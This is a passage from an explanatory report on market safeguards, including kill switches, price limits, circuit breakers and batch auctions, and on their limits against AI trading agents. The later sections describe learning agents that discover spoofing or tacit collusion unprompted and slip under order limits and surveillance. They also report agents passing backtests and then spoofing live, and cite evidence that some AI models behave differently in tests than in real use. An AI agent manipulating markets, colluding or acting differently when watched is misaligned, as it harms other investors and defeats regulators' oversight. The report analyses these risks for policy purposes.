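Firms must also have a kill switch that can cancel all their orders at once. It helps only if someone notices the fault and knows which program to stop. Knight's staff spent 45 minutes looking for the source of their fault. RTS 6 therefore requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor trading as it happens. But a kill switch doesn't undo trades, so the firm keeps whatever positions the program built. If many market makers stop their programs at the same time, they also remove the bids that sellers need, as happened in 2010.

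Firms seem to be better at controlling outgoing orders than at testing their algorithms. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten UK firms that trade with their own money, and all had adequate controls on outgoing orders. But some used fairly simple simulations that did not appear to cover a wide range of market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms from vendors relied on the vendors' tests. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator required formal attestations from two of the ten to make sure they improved.

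### Price limits on single stocks

Since 2013, US exchanges have used a system called Limit Up-Limit Down to prevent shares from trading too far from their recent prices. According to NYSE, it replaced the single-stock circuit breakers introduced after the 2010 crash. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, explains that the limits depend on a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches a limit and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

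According to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*, shares in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, another index of large companies, can trade no more than 5% above or below the average if they cost more than $3. For example, a share that has averaged $50 can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. Smaller companies and cheaper shares have wider limits. On 6 May 2010, when Accenture's shares fell to one cent, this rule would at first have stopped them from trading below about $38.

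The price limits move with the share price, so they slow a fall but don't cap the total loss. If trading pauses after each 5% fall and reopens at the lower price, a share that falls five times loses about 23%.

The system's hardest test came on 24 August 2015, when it produced 1,278 trading halts. InvestmentNews reports that 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products, while about 80% of such products had none. The halts prevented some sales at very low prices, but they also made arbitrage riskier. A program that buys an underpriced fund and sells the fund's underlying shares may be unable to complete the trade if the fund is halted partway through.

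The New York Stock Exchange's protections against a severe sell-off also contributed to the trouble that morning. They caused the late openings that made the funds hard to value, and the funds' prices then fell far enough to trigger the halts. None of these mechanisms involved an opponent model.

### Halting the whole market

The US market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop trading for 15 minutes, unless they happen at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

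The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger on 24 August 2015, although the SPY fund fell by 7.8%. The breaker depends on the S&P 500 index, which counts each share at its last price until it starts trading that day, so the index fell less than the fund.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger on 6 May 2010 because its first threshold was then a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The current threshold is a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which was down 8.6% at its low that day. The current rule would therefore have halted trading, but only near the bottom of the crash. The halt would have prevented many of the absurd trades in individual shares, but it would also have delayed the recovery, which was well under way within 15 minutes.

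China's experience shows that the thresholds themselves can create a problem. In January 2016, its stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index and closed the market after a 7% move. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of the new rule, and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators withdrew the breaker that night.

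The thresholds of China's circuit breaker were close together. After a halt at 5%, prices had to fall only another 2.1% to close the market for the day, so anyone who needed cash had a strong reason to sell immediately. Economists call this rush to sell before a halt the magnet effect. In the US, prices have to fall a further 6.5% after the first halt to reach the second threshold, which only pauses trading again. Chinese investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including worries about the currency, so the circuit breaker may have worsened the falls without causing all of them.

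The current US market-wide circuit breaker has triggered only in March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. The times and closing prices come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Fall reaches 7% | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
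| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, prices ended lower than where trading had stopped. The halts may still have helped, because a pause can give buyers time to arrive even though it can't reverse bad news. These declines were not flash crashes, and ordinary reactions to news and prices can explain them without opponent modelling.

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds. Its members came from the exchanges and FINRA, and its advisers included large trading firms such as Citadel Securities, Jane Street and Virtu, so it was partly judging its own system. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, which is more independent, also found that the halts helped overall and encouraged buying of the worst-hit shares, although volatility and spreads rose immediately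 after trading resumed.

In another study of the same halts, summarised by John Lothian News, trading costs fell on average after trading resumed. Traders also tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, which is evidence against a magnet effect in the US.

Trading halts also need to be coordinated across markets. During the 2016 sterling crash, a pause in futures trading cut off prices that some market makers' programs relied on. After March 2020, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange arranged for share-index futures to reopen five minutes before shares do, so that traders would have a price to refer to.

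### Batch auctions and the cost of speed

Circuit breakers don't affect the daily races between fast traders. Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at $50.02, and a jump in index futures shows that the shares are now worth $50.10. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while other firms try to buy the shares. Whoever's message reaches the exchange first wins, so a firm that is a millionth of a second faster can earn $80.

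Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured such races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (2022). They used London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they could identify the losers as well as the winners. For each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK-listed companies, they found about one race a minute. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume.

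The races cost investors around half a basis point of everything they traded, or about 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that eliminating the races would lower the cost of liquidity by 17%, and that roughly $5 billion a year was at stake in share trading worldwide. The worldwide figure is less certain because it assumes other markets resemble London.

A frequent batch auction removes most of the advantage of being slightly faster. The exchange collects orders for a short period, perhaps a tenth of a second, then executes them together at a single price. In the example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the other firms would have to outbid one another, so the price would rise towards $50.10 and the market maker would lose little or nothing. Some exchanges offer such auctions, but most share trading remains continuous.

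Batch auctions would help less with crashes. They would give programs slightly more time between reactions, but ten rounds of selling could still finish in a second. They wouldn't stop order anticipation either, because an institution that splits its order across hundreds of auctions still leaves a pattern. Firms can win a race by reacting to public prices, so the measured cost of races mostly reflects speed rather than opponent modelling.

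### Why these tools miss learned manipulation

Order limits and circuit breakers respond to unusual sizes and prices, but an agent can manipulate a market with ordinary ones. Sarao's 2,000-contract orders were the largest the exchange allowed. Spoofing may also move the price by only one tick at a time, far too little to trigger a price limit.

Collusion can make these safeguards even less likely to trigger. In the earlier share example, colluding speculators send smaller orders than competing ones and move the price less. A kill switch doesn't help because the agents appear to be working and are making money, so their owners have no reason to look for a problem.

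Testing could catch some misconduct, but only if firms test for it. The FCA found that some firms concentrated on whether their algorithms worked properly and considered misconduct more thoroughly after trading than during testing. Its previous review, in 2018, had also called for firms to improve how they considered conduct risks. An agent could also pass a test on past prices and then learn to spoof in the real market, where its orders move the price.

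Firms and exchanges also search trading records for signs of abuse. This works best when one trader repeatedly places and cancels orders in a single market. It works less well when an agent loses money in one market to gain in another. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (Azzutti, 2024) lists the lack of cross-market supervision among the EU's shortcomings.

### The problem of intent

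Even if investigators find harmful trading, they may be unable to show that anyone broke the law. The US ban on spoofing applies only if the trader intended to cancel the orders, as Sarao admitted he did. If an agent discovers spoofing by itself, it may be that no one at the firm had that intent. The agent's table contains estimates of profit, and it is doubtful that these count as legal intent.

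Azzutti distinguishes four ways AI can be involved in market manipulation: a person may deliberately misuse it, a person may manipulate the market by deceiving it, it may cause manipulation unintentionally, or it may engage in misconduct autonomously. Intent is easiest to establish when a person misuses or deceives the AI, because investigators can examine that person's messages and instructions. If the AI acts autonomously, investigators may also struggle to prove negligence, because the firm can argue that it could not have foreseen the strategy. That argument is weaker if the firm saw suspicious trading and left the AI running.

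EU law relies less on intent than US law does. The Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and regulators can impose fines without proving intent. Criminal penalties generally require proof of intent. The owner of a spoofing agent could therefore face a fine in the EU for conduct that US authorities might find hard to prosecute as spoofing.

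Competition law has a similar difficulty with collusion. US law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and EU law also covers firms that knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Dou and colleagues' agents never communicated, and in very noisy markets they did not even threaten to punish one another, so nothing they did resembled an agreement.

### Liability, effects and simulation

One solution is to hold the firm that deploys an agent responsible for what the agent does. EU rules already partly do this. ESMA states that an investment firm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules on algorithmic trading, even if it bought the algorithm from a vendor. The firm must also be able to suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent. These duties mainly concern controls, so they do not automatically make the firm guilty of manipulation when its agent misleads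 the market.

Liability gives firms a reason to look for problems only if regulators detect enough of them. In the earlier example, spoofing earns an agent $1,000 a day against an expected fine of $500. If better surveillance makes a fine ten times as likely, the expected fine becomes $5,000 and spoofing is no longer profitable.

Another approach, which Azzutti proposes, is to define manipulation in terms of harm and to create several layers of liability. This would avoid the question of what an agent intended, but it could also catch innocent traders. Suppose one in 1,000 suspicious patterns is manipulation, and a test detects 90% of the real cases while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Out of a million patterns, it would flag 900 real cases and 9,990 innocent ones. Only about 8% of the flagged patterns would be manipulation, so regulators would still need to investigate each one.

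Judging collusion by its effects would be even harder. In the share example, an investigator who sees the collusive price of $50.60 can't recognise it as collusive without knowing that the speculators valued the share at $51.20. A regulator could perhaps ask firms for their internal valuations, but a learning agent may not record any.

Simulation could catch harmful behaviour before it affects anyone. Spoofing would show up only if the simulated market included traders who react to standing orders, and collusion only if it included other learning agents, preferably ones trained separately. A firm could then change the agent's rewards, as Byrd did with his recogniser. But a good result shows only that the agent behaved well with those particular traders, and Breeden notes evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real situations.

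These approaches work best together. Testing algorithms in simulation is most promising for spoofing, which researchers can already reproduce, and liability gives firms a reason to take the tests seriously. An effects-based rule could cover harm that the tests miss, though it would need a high standard of proof to avoid discouraging ordinary market making. None of these approaches deals well with herding, in which every firm may have a sensible reason to sell.

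### What regulators are considering

The EU has not created special rules for AI trading. Its general AI law, the AI Act, does not currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, according to ESMA, although the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. In its briefing, ESMA applies the existing rules to AI, saying that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions and should consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when setting order limits. Azzutti would go further, with requirements that depend on how risky an AI trading system is and apply from design through use.

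The most recent step in the US concerned agents that trade for ordinary customers. Finder reviewed the terms of five platforms offering these agents and found that all five placed the risk of bad trades on the customer. Some also offered protections, such as Coinbase, which let customers cap the agent's capital and the size of its trades.

On 23 June 2026, seven members of Congress wrote to the SEC to ask who is responsible when these agents go wrong (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked 13 questions, including whether AI developers must register as brokers or advisers, whether the SEC had studied herding, and whether existing law was sufficient. They requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reported finding no public reply by 13 August. The letter places no new duties on anyone.

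The Bank of England has moved further from its earlier position. Seers (2026) reports that it insisted for years that existing rules could handle the risks of AI. But in June, Breeden said those rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action was unlikely to be realistic. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* describes the measure that drew the most attention, a control that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

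Breeden's wording was more cautious than the headline. She said simulations could be used to explore whether such a control was needed, and whether agents' goals could include public objectives as well as profit. For example, an agent might lose part of its reward whenever it sold heavily into a falling market. Neither idea is a formal proposal yet.

A market-wide kill switch would also be hard to design. If it stopped only AI agents, regulators would need to know which orders came from them, and a firm might disguise its agent's orders to keep trading. The switch could also remove agents that were buying. If it stopped everyone, it would work much like a circuit breaker and might begin too late to prevent most of the fall.

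Limits on borrowing would act earlier. Advisor Perspectives suggests them, along with simulation and the disclosure of agents' objectives. In the earlier multiplier example, removing the forced sales would reduce the total fall in a thin market from 10% to about 3.3%, whether or not any of the programs used AI.
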